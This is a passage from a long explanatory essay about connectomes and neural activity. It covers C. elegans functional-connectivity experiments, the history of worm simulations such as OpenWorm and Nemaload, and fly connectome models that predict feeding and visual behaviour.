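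Randi and colleagues then repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts the release of neuropeptides and monoamines. A smaller proportion of pairs responded, and those responses matched the wiring somewhat better, though still poorly. The clearest case was RID, a neuron with few and weak outgoing connections. Stimulating it activated the neurons URX, ADL and AWB in normal worms, but these responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. The shortest wired routes from RID to the cells they checked took two or three steps, and all relied on a single-contact synapse that appeared in only one of four mapped worms.

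Fifty-three pairs, equal to about 4% of the functionally connected pairs, responded in normal worms but reliably failed to respond in the mutants, which makes them candidates for purely extrasynaptic communication. The true share is probably larger, since the test misses pairs that communicate both with and without wires. Their signals were about as fast as those of other pairs. Some neuropeptides seem to carry messages much as ordinary neurotransmitters do, though biologists had mostly thought of them as slowly adjusting how excitable neurons are.

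The experiment has limits. The added genes slowed the worms to 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second when free to crawl, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, and may also have changed how their neurons signal. The researchers stimulated only one neuron at a time, so the experiment cannot show how the effects of two active neurons combine.

### Why the two networks look so different

Some of the same researchers then asked whether the signals follow the broad organisation of the map, even if they do not follow its individual connections. *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) compared the wiring of 188 head neurons with the responses in Randi's atlas. It used a statistical method that sorts neurons into communities, whose members have similar patterns of connection.

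| Property | Wiring | Signalling |
|---|---|---|
| One-way links among the 188 neurons | 3,250 | 1,151 |
| Communities | 20 | 6 |
| Odds that left-right partners share a community | 38 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Overall direction | from sensory neurons through interneurons to motor neurons | no clear direction |

The communities hardly matched, scoring 0.105 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The main exception was the pharynx, which forms its own community in both networks, perhaps because only two synaptic connections link it to the rest of the nervous system.

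The best-connected neurons also differed. Sixteen neurons form a tightly linked group of hubs in the signalling network, but only two of them, AVEL and AVER, which help drive backward movement, are also among the hubs of the wiring. Across all neurons, the correlation between the number of wired partners and the number of signalling partners was only 0.22.

Some of this may come from the measurements. Neurons that the researchers had observed or stimulated more often tended to have more signalling partners (a correlation of 0.71), though Dvali and colleagues found that this did not fully explain which neurons were hubs. The number of communities depends partly on the method and the neurons included. In 2024, Emmons divided the wiring of the whole animal into only 10, which he could match to broad categories of behaviour. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* also cites contrary evidence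 about hubs, from recordings in which the wiring's hub neurons were strongly associated with activity across the brain and inhibiting several of them disrupted the overall pattern.

A more basic limitation of the comparison is that the wiring corresponds to W, while the measured responses correspond to (I − W)⁻¹, which adds up the effects of all the routes. The two can look very different even if every signal travels through the wiring. Dvali and colleagues accept that indirect routes contribute to the mismatch. Their results show that nobody should read a neuron's influence directly off the diagram, but leave open whether someone could calculate it from the diagram with the right weights.

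### Fitting the missing numbers

In a noiseless linear network, someone who had measured every response could calculate the weights as W = I − R⁻¹, where R is the full matrix of responses. But a third of the pairs of head neurons have no measurement, and Randi and colleagues think inferring direct connections might require cleaner recordings than theirs.

With fewer measurements, many sets of weights fit equally well. Suppose a researcher knows only that B's response to A is +0.5. The direct weight could be 1 and the indirect route −0.5, or they could be 2.5 and −2. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crustaceans, varying synapse strengths and cell properties. Very different settings produced almost indistinguishable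 rhythms.

This is a problem for anyone who wants the true parameters, but it matters less to someone who only wants to predict activity. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a theory of what modellers can infer when they know the connections but not the physiology of each neuron. They used pairs of artificial networks, as Beiran explains in a talk, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. The "teacher" network stands for the real nervous system. The "student" has the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties, which a computer adjusts until the student reproduces the teacher's activity.

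A student with the teacher's connections could often do the same task with quite different activity inside. Adding recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could make the student's unrecorded neurons match as well. The number of neurons that must be recorded depends more on how many independent patterns the activity contains than on the size of the network. If most neurons rise and fall in a few shared patterns, recording a few well-chosen neurons reveals much about the rest. The theory also helps experimenters choose which neurons to record. However, it assumes that the student has the right connections and the right kind of equations, and a worm model may have neither.

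### A model that uses the real wiring

The strongest evidence that the worm's map is useful comes from a model of this sort, which Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and their colleagues at Princeton describe in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*. The model resembles x = Wx + u, except that activity unfolds over time and includes random noise. An entry of W can be nonzero only where the connectome has a synapse. The researchers fitted those entries to recordings of stimulated worms, then tested the model on other worms.

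The model's predictions matched the measured responses of individual neurons 92% as well as repeated measurements matched each other. Responses vary between measurements, so even a second set of recordings would predict the first imperfectly. The 92% is relative to that limit, and is not the share of predictions that were right. The model also accounted for responses between neurons with no direct connection by passing signals through other neurons, and it could predict the activity of withheld neurons from the activity of the rest.

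A model with so many adjustable numbers might fit the data whatever its wiring, as the virtual fly with a worm's brain may have done. Creamer's team therefore also fitted models with equally few connections but in scrambled places. These did much worse, so the locations of the worm's synapses must carry information about how its neurons affect one another.

The failure that Randi and colleagues reported seems to have had more to do with wrong numbers and equations than with a useless wiring diagram. Both teams worked in Leifer's laboratory and used the same kind of data, but the earlier simulation relied on standard assumptions about how neurons behave, and even the version with fitted weights made simplifying assumptions. The newer model learned more from the recordings. The two studies also scored success differently, since only the newer one measured its model against the reproducibility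 of the data.

The model is harder to reconcile with extrasynaptic signalling. Adding connections that are absent from the wiring diagram did not improve its predictions, and Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires". Yet the mutants show that some responses depend on chemicals released outside synapses. Such signals may be important for particular pairs of neurons but too rare to change the overall score. Creamer also suggested that variation between animals could hide some of them. Or the model may represent a neuropeptide's effect as passing through a chain of synapses that happens to connect the same two neurons. It would then predict the response correctly but give the wrong cause, and it might fail in a worm that could not release the peptide.

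Hannes Buelow of Albert Einstein College of Medicine, who was not part of the research, considers the result potentially a significant advance, but says researchers cannot tell from the model where the causal relationship between wiring and activity comes from. He proposes testing the model on a part of the nervous system whose pathways biologists already understand fairly well, such as the sensory system.

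### When scrambled wiring does better

Other researchers have scrambled connectomes and found that the scrambled versions perform as well as the originals or better. Many use reservoir computing, where they feed a stream of inputs into a fixed network and train only the final step, which turns the network's activity into an answer. This lets them test whether a brain's wiring works better as the fixed network than random wiring does.

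*Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) summarises several such tests on human and other primate connectomes. In one, a human connectome retained its recent inputs better than 1,000 rewired versions, but only near the border between activity that dies away and activity that becomes chaotic. The rewired versions did better on either side of that border, unless the researchers penalised them for the extra length of their connections. Another test, which compared human, macaque and marmoset connectomes, found that brain-like networks did as well as standard artificial reservoirs, as long as their connections were random and diverse enough.

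When researchers compare a connectome with a scrambled version, the result can also depend on how they scramble it. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) reports that simulated animals with randomised wiring evolved to perform better than animals with a simplified fly connectome. But randomising the wiring had also changed the connections between sensory and motor neurons, and a shortcut between them is an advantage in itself in a task where a quick reaction helps.

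None of this conflicts with Creamer's result, because a network that performs a task well need not describe an animal well. A street map of London predicts the city's traffic better than a scrambled map does, even if cars would move faster on a grid. The reservoir tests measure how well a brain's wiring performs a task chosen by the researchers. Creamer's team tested whether the worm's wiring helps predict what happens in the worm, which is the question that matters for reverse-engineering.

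### What biologists can already predict

The touch reflex remains one of the best examples of what biologists can learn by combining the map with experiments. In *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985) traced the response to six touch cells, five pairs of interneurons and 69 motor neurons. They killed touch cells and interneurons, and found that a touch near the head acts through two routes, via the interneurons AVD and AVB, while a touch near the tail acts through PVC.

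Researchers used the wiring diagram to choose which neurons to test, but they needed the laser to find out which ones produce the movement. The touch cells also connect to many neurons that probably play no part in it. As the worm matures, the circuit gains a route through AVB and new gap junctions linking the touch cells at the front.

Researchers have used the map in the same way in more recent experiments. Biologists had expected the neuron AVJ to promote forward movement after the worm lays eggs. Randi and colleagues found that stimulating AVJ also activates AVD, a neuron associated with moving backwards. AVJ connects to AVD through both chemical synapses and gap junctions, so both the wiring and the recording support a second role for AVJ.

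Researchers have also predicted the worm's actions without using the wiring diagram. In *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands*, Connor Brennan and Alexander Proekt (2019) used recordings of many neurons in immobilised worms. The activity tends to follow a few loops, each a recurring sequence of network states. Their model tracks only which loop the activity is on and how far along it is. From these it predicts when the next command to move will come, up to 30 seconds ahead.

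The model's predictions held for worms whose data had not been used to build it, even though individual neurons behaved differently from worm to worm. Details that vary between animals may therefore matter little for some predictions. But like the 2026 model of the worm's movements, this one has to start from a recording, and it outputs only commands inferred from the activity of worms that could not crawl.

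### What "nobody can predict it from the connectome" means

The second premise of the argument from the worm is that the wiring diagram does not determine what the worm's neurons do. This is accurate in the sense that nobody who knows only which neurons connect, and through how many contacts, can reliably calculate how the neurons will respond when one of them becomes active, or what the worm will do in most new situations. Those calculations would also require the sign and strength of each connection, the electrical behaviour of each neuron, the extrasynaptic signals, and the worm's current state and past experience.

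The wiring diagram still helps predict what the worm's neurons do. Once researchers fit the missing connection strengths to recordings, they can use the map to predict well how individual neurons respond in immobilised worms. No one has yet extended this to everything a freely moving worm does. Varshney and colleagues anticipated much of this when they wrote that wiring alone might not be enough to explain a nervous system, but that it was probably necessary.

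## Attempts to simulate the worm, from the 1990s to OpenWorm in 2026

To simulate the worm's nervous system, researchers have to measure, fit or guess the numbers that the wiring diagram lacks. Most projects since the 1990s have fitted or guessed them, and some ended before they had a working model.

### Early plans and partial models

Asterisk traces the work back to 1991, when Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a biophysical model of how the worm moves. The first plan to simulate a whole worm, NemaSys, followed in about 1997 at the University of Oregon. It aimed to model the body, every neuron, every synapse and neuromuscular junction, and all the senses. According to OpenWorm's history of the field, the group released four papers on pieces of the model but never finished the whole. Much of the published work was about chemotaxis, in which a worm steers by the chemicals around it. The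 blogger Jeff Kaufman, who surveyed these projects in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011), could not tell whether NemaSys had ever received funding.

In 1998 researchers from Sony, Keio University and the University of Maryland published an initial report on a similar plan, the Perfect *C. elegans* Project. Their simulation was still incomplete, and Kaufman found no later work from them.

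The Virtual *C. elegans* project at Hiroshima University got further. In about 2004 its researchers simulated the worm's body and the circuits that control its movement. When they gave the simulated worm a virtual poke on the head, it backed away, as a real worm does. They knew which neurons connect but not how strongly, so they used a machine-learning algorithm to find connection strengths that would produce the retreat. The retreat therefore reveals little about the real animal, and the same is true of the walking fly that Brunton and colleagues built two decades later. Nobody checked the Hiroshima model's connection strengths against a living worm. According to Asterisk, the simulated worm could do little except respond to pokes.

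Other groups concentrated on the body. In many early models friction was the same at every point and in every direction, so the simulated worm could not crawl normally. Jordan Boyle and Netta Cohen at the University of Leeds published a better two-dimensional model in 2009, and Roger Mailler's group at the University of Tulsa published a three-dimensional one in 2010. OpenWorm later borrowed from the Leeds work.

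### Nemaload

David Dalrymple, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought these projects lacked the right data. He compared the connectome to a circuit diagram that shows the wires but none of the components. In 2011 he started Nemaload, a project to measure how the neurons affect one another in living worms.

Dalrymple planned to use optogenetics, the control of neurons with light. An automated microscope would switch individual neurons on or off thousands of times and record what the rest of the network did. After each trial, a statistical model would choose the most informative neuron to disturb next. He hoped to have the device within a year or two.

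He left the project in 2012 without a simulation, although OpenWorm's history dates the project's end to October 2013. *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021), a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes his later remark that he would not have had to cancel the project if he had started with $1 million.

In 2014 Timothy Busbice, one of OpenWorm's founders, used the connectome to control a small robot without such measurements. Kaufman, in *We Haven’t Uploaded Worms* (2014), inferred that Busbice had set every connection to +1 or −1. Kaufman could not work out how Busbice had decided which connections were inhibitory, but suspected that the signs came from the Hiroshima model, where an algorithm had chosen them because they worked.

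### How OpenWorm's model works

On 1 January 2010 the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. Stephen Larson, a graduate student in neuroscience in San Diego, took up the idea, and a year later they founded OpenWorm with a few others. They soon recruited two Russian researchers, Andrey Palyanov and Sergey Khayrulin, who had already built a moving virtual worm called CyberElegans. OpenWorm aims to model every cell of the worm in one open-source simulation, and to have the animal's behaviour emerge from the simulated cells.

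The neural part of the model is a program called c302, which can generate the network at several levels of detail. At the simplest level, each neuron adds up its inputs and sends a pulse when the total passes a threshold. At the most detailed, each neuron consists of several connected compartments with their own voltages. OpenWorm recommends a level in between, where a neuron has a single voltage V that follows an equation of the kind Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley devised for nerve cells:

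C · dV/dt = Σ gₖ(Eₖ − V) + I

Here C is the cell's capacity to store charge, and I is the current arriving from other cells. The sum runs over the types of ion channel, the pores that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. Each type has a conductance gₖ, which measures how easily current flows through it and may change with the voltage. Each type also pulls the voltage towards its own value Eₖ. Synapses at this level are graded, meaning that the signal grows smoothly with the sender's voltage. This suits the worm's neurons, which mostly don't spike.

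OpenWorm gives all 302 neurons the same four types of ion channel: one for calcium, two for potassium, and a general leak. It took the channels' properties from studies of the worm's muscles. Every synapse starts from the same baseline strength, 0.09 nanosiemens. In the model, a touch-sensing cell and a motor neuron therefore differ only in what they connect to.

The body is a separate program, Sibernetic, which represents the worm and its surroundings as about 100,000 particles. Some behave as liquid, some as elastic tissue, and some as solid boundaries. Sibernetic uses smoothed particle hydrodynamics, a method that works out the local density at each particle i from the masses m of its neighbours:

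ρᵢ = Σⱼ mⱼ K(rᵢⱼ)

The function K gives a neighbour less influence the greater its distance rᵢⱼ. If the particles crowd together, the density rises, and the program pushes them apart with enough pressure to keep the liquid from compressing. Elastic forces hold the tissue in shape.

The two programs are connected by 95 model muscle cells. When motor neurons excite a muscle cell, its simulated calcium level rises, and Sibernetic turns the calcium into a force that contracts that part of the body. The body sends no signals back to the neurons, so the simulated worm can't sense touch or how far it has bent.

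A simulated worm can crawl at a realistic speed without simulated neurons. In a simulation that OpenWorm (2023) presented in a poster at a conference in Glasgow, the body crawled over a wet surface at 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres per second, about as fast as a real worm. The researchers had generated the muscle contractions artificially, as waves travelling down the body, so the simulation tested only the body's mechanics.

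### Volunteers and money

Volunteers have done most of the work on OpenWorm, coordinating mainly through online chat and video calls. The project raised $121,000 on Kickstarter in May 2014. Amazon donated cloud-computing credits the next year, and Google's Summer of Code programme sponsored two volunteers in 2014 and one in 2015. Academic researchers have also contributed, and University College London has advertised a paid research post to work on several parts of the project, according to OpenWorm.

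John White, who traced the original wiring diagram, recently gave OpenWorm his share of the Wiley Prize. Larson writes in *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm* that the gift will pay to update the Worm Browser, an online atlas of the worm's anatomy, and to help students travel to conferences. Spending the money this way will do little to advance the simulation.

Larson told CNN in 2015 that OpenWorm was 20 to 30% of the way to where it needed to be. The project published several papers together in 2018, including descriptions of c302 and the body model, which are still the core of the simulation in 2026.

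### OpenWorm in 2026

OpenWorm's *Modeling Phase Roadmap* (2026) describes the current state of the project. The basic simulation combines 302 identical neurons, 95 muscle cells and the particle body, and a standard run simulates 15 milliseconds. A real worm crawling at 0.15 millimetres per second would move about two thousandths of a millimetre in that time, or 0.2% of its length. Longer simulations are possible, but the program that makes videos of them runs out of memory after about two seconds.

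According to the roadmap, OpenWorm has compared the model's movement with recordings of real worms and found its speed, curvature and wave frequency within 15% of normal. But the roadmap also lists the comparison software as broken and ten other test scripts as missing. A 15-millisecond run is far too short to contain one full bend of a crawling worm, so the wave frequency must have come from something else. Without a longer run that other people can repeat, the claim is weak evidence that the neurons make the worm crawl properly.

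The plan for the rest of the animal has several phases:

| Phase | What it would add | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software that anyone can install, with automatic tests | mid-June 2026 |
| 2 | Ion-channel properties predicted by AI models of proteins | late June 2026 |
| 3 | 128 distinct classes of neuron in place of identical ones | September 2026 |
| 4 | Touch and other senses, feedback from the body, neuropeptides | December 2026 |
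| 5 | Pharynx, intestine and egg-laying system | June 2027 |
| 6 | All 959 cells of the adult body outside the germ line, in a public viewer | none |

The roadmap still lists all six phases as proposed or waiting for earlier work, and records none of the 2026 milestones as met. The December milestone depends on the first and third phases, so OpenWorm is unlikely to reach it on time. Three further phases, for chemical signalling inside cells, development and the male worm, are only outlined.

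The first phase is mostly routine software work. OpenWorm estimates that its five parts would take about 133 hours in total, or less than a month for one full-time engineer. Each part still needs a leader. OpenWorm says volunteers can make progress without leaders, but the modelling can't properly start until the phase is done.

The third phase is harder scientifically. OpenWorm wants to use the genes a neuron expresses to estimate how many channels of each type it has, and to calibrate these estimates with electrical recordings from about 20 neurons. It acknowledges that this may fail. It would count a 20% improvement in the match with measured functional connectivity as a success. Its example is a correlation that rises from 0.3 to 0.36, which would still be below its own pass mark of 0.5.

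OpenWorm's *Frequently Asked Questions* is more optimistic. It answers "Yes!" to the question of whether the project simulates the worm's behaviours, and says that OpenWorm simulates crawling today, with neurons, muscles and a body that it has validated against real worms. It doesn't mention the 15-millisecond runs. It also describes tests that block code that would make the model less accurate, but the roadmap lists automatic testing as still to be built.

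The two documents differ on timing as well. In the *Frequently Asked Questions*, OpenWorm expects to reach 959 cells in about 18 months and four phases. The roadmap sets out six phases for this, doesn't commit to completion dates, and gives no date at all for the last phase. The two also number the phases differently, so they probably come from different versions of the plan. The roadmap is the better guide because it lists specific faults and the work needed to fix them. The documents agree on staffing. The *Frequently Asked Questions* describes two important maintainer roles as vacant and says the project has "not enough hands".

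### The Beijing model

In 2024, a team from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University published BAAIWorm, a model of the worm's brain, body and surroundings. Its neurons are more realistic than those in OpenWorm's basic simulation. According to OpenWorm, which plans to reuse some of the model's parts, the Beijing team adjusted the strength of each synapse separately until the model matched functional connectivity across the worm's brain. Because these strengths were fitted to the activity of neurons rather than to one desired movement, as the Hiroshima model's were, they are more likely to resemble the real ones, though other sets of strengths might match the same data.

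*The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* notes that the model includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons and doesn't learn, and that its simulated worm can only zigzag forwards.

### What people predicted, and what happened

Dalrymple made the boldest forecast, in a comment on *Whole Brain Emulation* (2011), an earlier version of Kaufman's survey, posted on LessWrong. He expected to finish simulating the worm in two to three years and wrote that he would be "Extremely Suprised" (his spelling) if the problem were still open in 2020. When another reader asked for probabilities, he gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by June 2014, and 99.8% by January 2020. No such simulation existed by either date. The original discussion links to entries for both forecasts on PredictionBook, a website for tracking predictions, although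 the 2021 review states that nobody entered them there. A later comment in the discussion reports that both were judged wrong.

One reader objected at the time that 99.8% left almost no room for ordinary setbacks, let alone a disaster that interrupted the research. Dalrymple replied that he was probably committing the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, but that knowing about it did not make it go away. Another reader correctly predicted, with 90% confidence, that there would be no emulation of the worm by 2015.

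Kaufman expected a worm simulation in about ten years. His often-quoted estimate of "probably hundreds of years" was for copying a human brain. *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* explains how he got from one to the other. People had been trying to simulate the worm for at least 15 years, so he assumed it would take 25 in total. He guessed that a human brain needed 100 times as much discovery, which gave 2,500 years, and that early success would attract enough people to speed up the work tenfold, which reduced the estimate to 250. He warned that the uncertainties were huge, and changing either factor could move the answer by centuries.

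His ten-year forecast for the worm also failed. In October 2021, *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* concluded that neither of the two projects that had seemed promising in 2011 had made significant progress. Nemaload had ended, and OpenWorm had no simulation that behaved like a worm. The article repeated Kaufman's estimate of hundreds of years.

The replies changed this account somewhat, and the author added links to them within a week. Dalrymple blamed a lack of funding and of career incentives for academics to do such work. He thought a working model required experiments that combined recording the whole nervous system with stimulating chosen neurons, and he had found none published. Another commenter argued that there had been a little progress. For example, a small project at Johns Hopkins University had set each connection's strength in proportion to its number of synapses, and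 its simulated worm turned back when it bumped into a wall.

Two years later Randi and colleagues published an experiment much like the one Dalrymple had been waiting for, though only for neurons in the head. The deadline in his forecast had passed three years earlier, and the data had taken more than a decade to arrive instead of a year or two. No model fitted to such recordings since then is a complete simulation of the animal.

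### Whether the data were missing

Researchers who have tried to simulate the worm blame missing data more often than anything else. The record supports them, since none of the projects had measurements of connection strength across the whole nervous system.

In 2011, Kaufman asked Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist interested in brain emulation, about the worm. Hayworth passed on advice from David Hall, a leading expert on the worm's anatomy, that nobody should spend time simulating it with the existing data, because biologists did not even know whether many synapses were excitatory or inhibitory. Larson disagreed. He argued that a simulation could start with placeholders for the unknown numbers, help researchers find which gaps mattered most, and take in better values as they arrived. The plan was reasonable, but it depended on somebody collecting the data, and few laboratories were doing so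 for a simulation.

The tools also arrived late, after Dalrymple had left Nemaload. Michael Skuhersky recounts in Asterisk that biologists developed brighter and more sensitive proteins for showing neural activity between 2013 and 2015. Faster microscopes appeared at about the same time, and these made it practical to film the activity of the whole brain.

Haspel and colleagues describe how to collect the missing data. Narrow channels of fluid would automatically carry worms to a microscope and line them up ten at a time, paralysed, in its field of view. The researchers would breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of responding to light, so a flash would activate an average of two neurons per worm, in a random combination that varies from worm to worm. About one worm in eight would have no responsive neurons and serve as a control. The researchers would identify the neurons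 by colour-coding and later preserve some of the same worms to map their wiring and molecules.

Researchers could use random combinations to find out how the effects of two neurons add up. In a simulated network of 100 neurons, Haspel and colleagues found that artificially disturbing the neurons improved predictions much more than recording for longer, and that doing both worked best.

Haspel and colleagues estimate that they need about 900,000 seconds of recordings, for instance 10 seconds from each of 90,000 worms. They give this as 250 days, but it is 250 hours. One set-up could process about 50,000 worms a year, so 90,000 would take a little under two years, or less with several set-ups. The estimate is very uncertain because nobody knows how complicated the worm's neurons are, and it leaves out the time to build and test the equipment. They don't give a cost.

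Their total is not enormous by current standards. Randi and colleagues recorded about 75 hours at most. The new experiments would differ mainly in covering the whole body instead of the head and in stimulating neurons in combination.

Ed Boyden and Konrad Kording, two of Haspel's co-authors, make a related proposal in The Transmitter. They argue that the existing datasets, besides being too small, come from different worms, so nobody can match a neuron's activity to its own wiring and molecules. They want researchers to stimulate and record a living worm, then preserve that worm, physically expand its tissue to make small structures visible, and map its connections and molecules. To check the resulting model, researchers could remove an ion channel from it and edit the same channel out of a real worm. Boyden and Kording give no cost or completion date either.

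### How hard anyone tried

Missing data is only part of the explanation, because somebody could have paid to collect it sooner. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* asks how hard people have tried to build a worm and answers "Pretty hard". There were many projects, but most were small. Kaufman listed everyone who seemed to have worked on simulating the worm before 2011 and found 16 people, several of whom had studied a single behaviour. He described groups trying for a while and then moving on.

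The sums were small too. OpenWorm raised $121,000 from the public, and Dalrymple thought $1 million would have kept Nemaload going. Meanwhile, the European Union put about €1 billion into the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 and aimed to simulate a human brain. By 2020, according to an account quoted in the 2021 review, Dalrymple believed that people could build the technology to measure the worm, but that nobody wanted it enough to do so.

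More money would not have guaranteed success. The Human Brain Project had far more than any worm project and still produced no working simulation of a brain. A larger team in Oregon in 1997 could have written better software but would have had no practical way to record the whole brain. The case for extra funding is strongest from about 2011, when optogenetics existed and someone with a plan to use it had run out of money. With more funding, the data might have arrived a few years earlier. People have not worked steadily on a simulation for the forty years since the map was published. The first plan for a whole worm came 11 years after the map, and large-scale experiments that stimulate individual neurons are only a few years old.

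### Whether the idea was wrong

A third explanation is that the projects misunderstood what a nervous system is. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* argues that they treated it as a circuit when it probably isn't one. It draws on thousands of hours of watching worms in graduate school, which showed that even genetically identical animals differ in how fast they move and how much they sleep. Worms also remember what made them sick and invent new behaviours.

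Kaufman complained in 2014 that all existing worm simulations kept their weights fixed and therefore could not learn. He suggested a test that involved training two groups of worms to respond to the same stimulus in opposite ways, scanning both groups, and checking whether simulations built from the scans respond as the original worms did. No project has come close to passing this test, and OpenWorm's roadmap has no phase for learning.

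A circuit model can include connections that change with experience, and neuropeptides can be added as a second set of connections. Creamer's team also predicted neural responses with a model confined to the wiring, which is evidence against the whole approach being mistaken, though their worms could not move and the recordings were short. The experiments that Haspel and colleagues propose would test the approach much better. If a model fitted to all those recordings still failed when worms met something new, the problem would probably be the kind of model rather than the amount of data. For now, the lack of suitable measurements is enough to explain why the simulations failed.

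## The fruit fly: predictions from a much larger wiring diagram

The argument from the worm depends on larger networks taking longer to understand, and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* offers a way to check whether they do. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the complete wiring diagram of an adult female's brain. It contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million chemical synapses, according to *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026). That is about 460 times as many neurons as the whole worm has.

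*Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) was published on the same day as the map. Seung used the wiring to argue that six types of visual neuron help the fly perceive shapes, and left testing this prediction to later experiments. Another group had already tested its own predictions about feeding and grooming in living flies, and most were right.

### A whole brain of identical neurons

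That group, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from an earlier release of the FlyWire map. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, one of the simplest models of a spiking cell. It has a voltage v and an input g, which follow two equations:

- dv/dt = (v₀ − v + g) / 20 ms
- dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

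Without input, the voltage drifts back to its resting value v₀, which is −52 millivolts. If input pushes it above −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike, returns to rest, and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike reaches the next neuron after 1.8 milliseconds and changes that neuron's g by

Δg = ± (number of synapses) × 0.275 mV

A single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 or more synapses. With fewer synapses, several spikes have to arrive close together.

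The sign depends on the sender's neurotransmitter, which a program had predicted from the electron-microscope images. Shiu and colleagues treated acetylcholine as excitatory, and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. They took every number from earlier research except the 0.275 millivolts. They chose that value so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would make MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube), fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model's predictions are therefore about which neurons carry the signal and how other tastes affect it, not about MN9's response to sugar.

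In the largest test, the researchers used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in the feeding area, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 of them did. So did 4 of the other 95. The model was right about 95% of the types, but predicting "no" for every type would have been right about 87%, because only 14 lifted the proboscis. The 10 correct predictions out of 11 are more impressive than the overall score.

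Some of the other predictions were surprising. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions, although biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to mild salt. In the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae, two groups of sensory neurons form 103 and 78 synapses onto the same neuron. The model predicted that only the first group would excite that neuron strongly, which the synapse counts alone would not suggest, and recordings confirmed it. In the model, the second group also excites three cells that inhibit the target, so the excitation and inhibition largely cancel out. Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested that explanation in flies.

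Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could check, 91% were right, or 84% excluding the test of 106 types. The predictions also depended on the wiring. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 before the shuffle. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a companion study that used the model to identify circuits that make a walking fly halt.

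Neurons in the model are silent until something stimulates them, so inhibiting them has no effect. This may be why the model missed Phantom, a neuron that probably promotes feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model also missed the importance of a neuron called Usnea. When the researchers disrupted neuropeptide processing in Usnea, flies behaved as if the neuron had been silenced, which suggests that it relies on signals the map does not show.

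### A visual system trained to detect motion

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a model of the fly's motion-detecting pathways and used training to fill in what the wiring diagram lacks. They pieced the diagram together from earlier, partial maps. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 columns that repeat across the eye.

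The researchers assumed that all neurons of a type behave alike, and that each synapse between the same two types has the same strength. This left 734 numbers to estimate: a reaction time and a resting voltage for each type, and a strength for each pair of connected types. Without the map, there would have been more than a million.

They set these numbers by training the network to estimate the motion in film clips, without using any recordings of neural activity. A small second network converted the neurons' activity into an estimate, but it received only one instant at a time, so any comparison between moments had to happen in the modelled neurons. The researchers trained 50 versions and compared the best with the results of 26 earlier studies of real flies.

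Biologists knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or to dimming. Together, the versions of the model predicted this correctly for all 32, and the version that performed best at the task was right for 30. The model also correctly identified two groups of cells, T4 and T5, as detectors of moving bright and dark edges. When the researchers kept the wiring and the signs of the connections but set the 734 numbers at random instead of training them, the network still predicted the responses to brightening and dimming well, but not the preferred directions of motion.

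Even together, the wiring and the task did not determine how every cell type would respond. One subtype of T4 responds to upward motion in real flies. In some trained versions of the model it did the same, in others it preferred downward motion, and in others it had no preference. The average task errors for these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the versions that preferred the wrong direction performed almost as well as the correct ones. A recording of this one cell type would have been enough to identify the correct group, which also gave the right responses for two of the cell types that feed into it.

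*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested the 50 versions on an illusion. Real flies turn when they see a stationary pattern of repeated brightness ramps, as if it were moving. Dhawan expected at least 35 versions to signal motion in the direction the fly turns. Only three did so for each of the pattern's two orientations, and none did for both. The versions also differed internally. When the output of T4 and T5 was silenced, 40 of them detected motion in at most two of eight clips, while the other ten detected it in more.

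### A brain and nerve cord in a simulated body

The FlyWire map covers only the brain. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) used a newer map that also includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. The paper simulated 172,433 neurons with Shiu's equations and parameter values unchanged.

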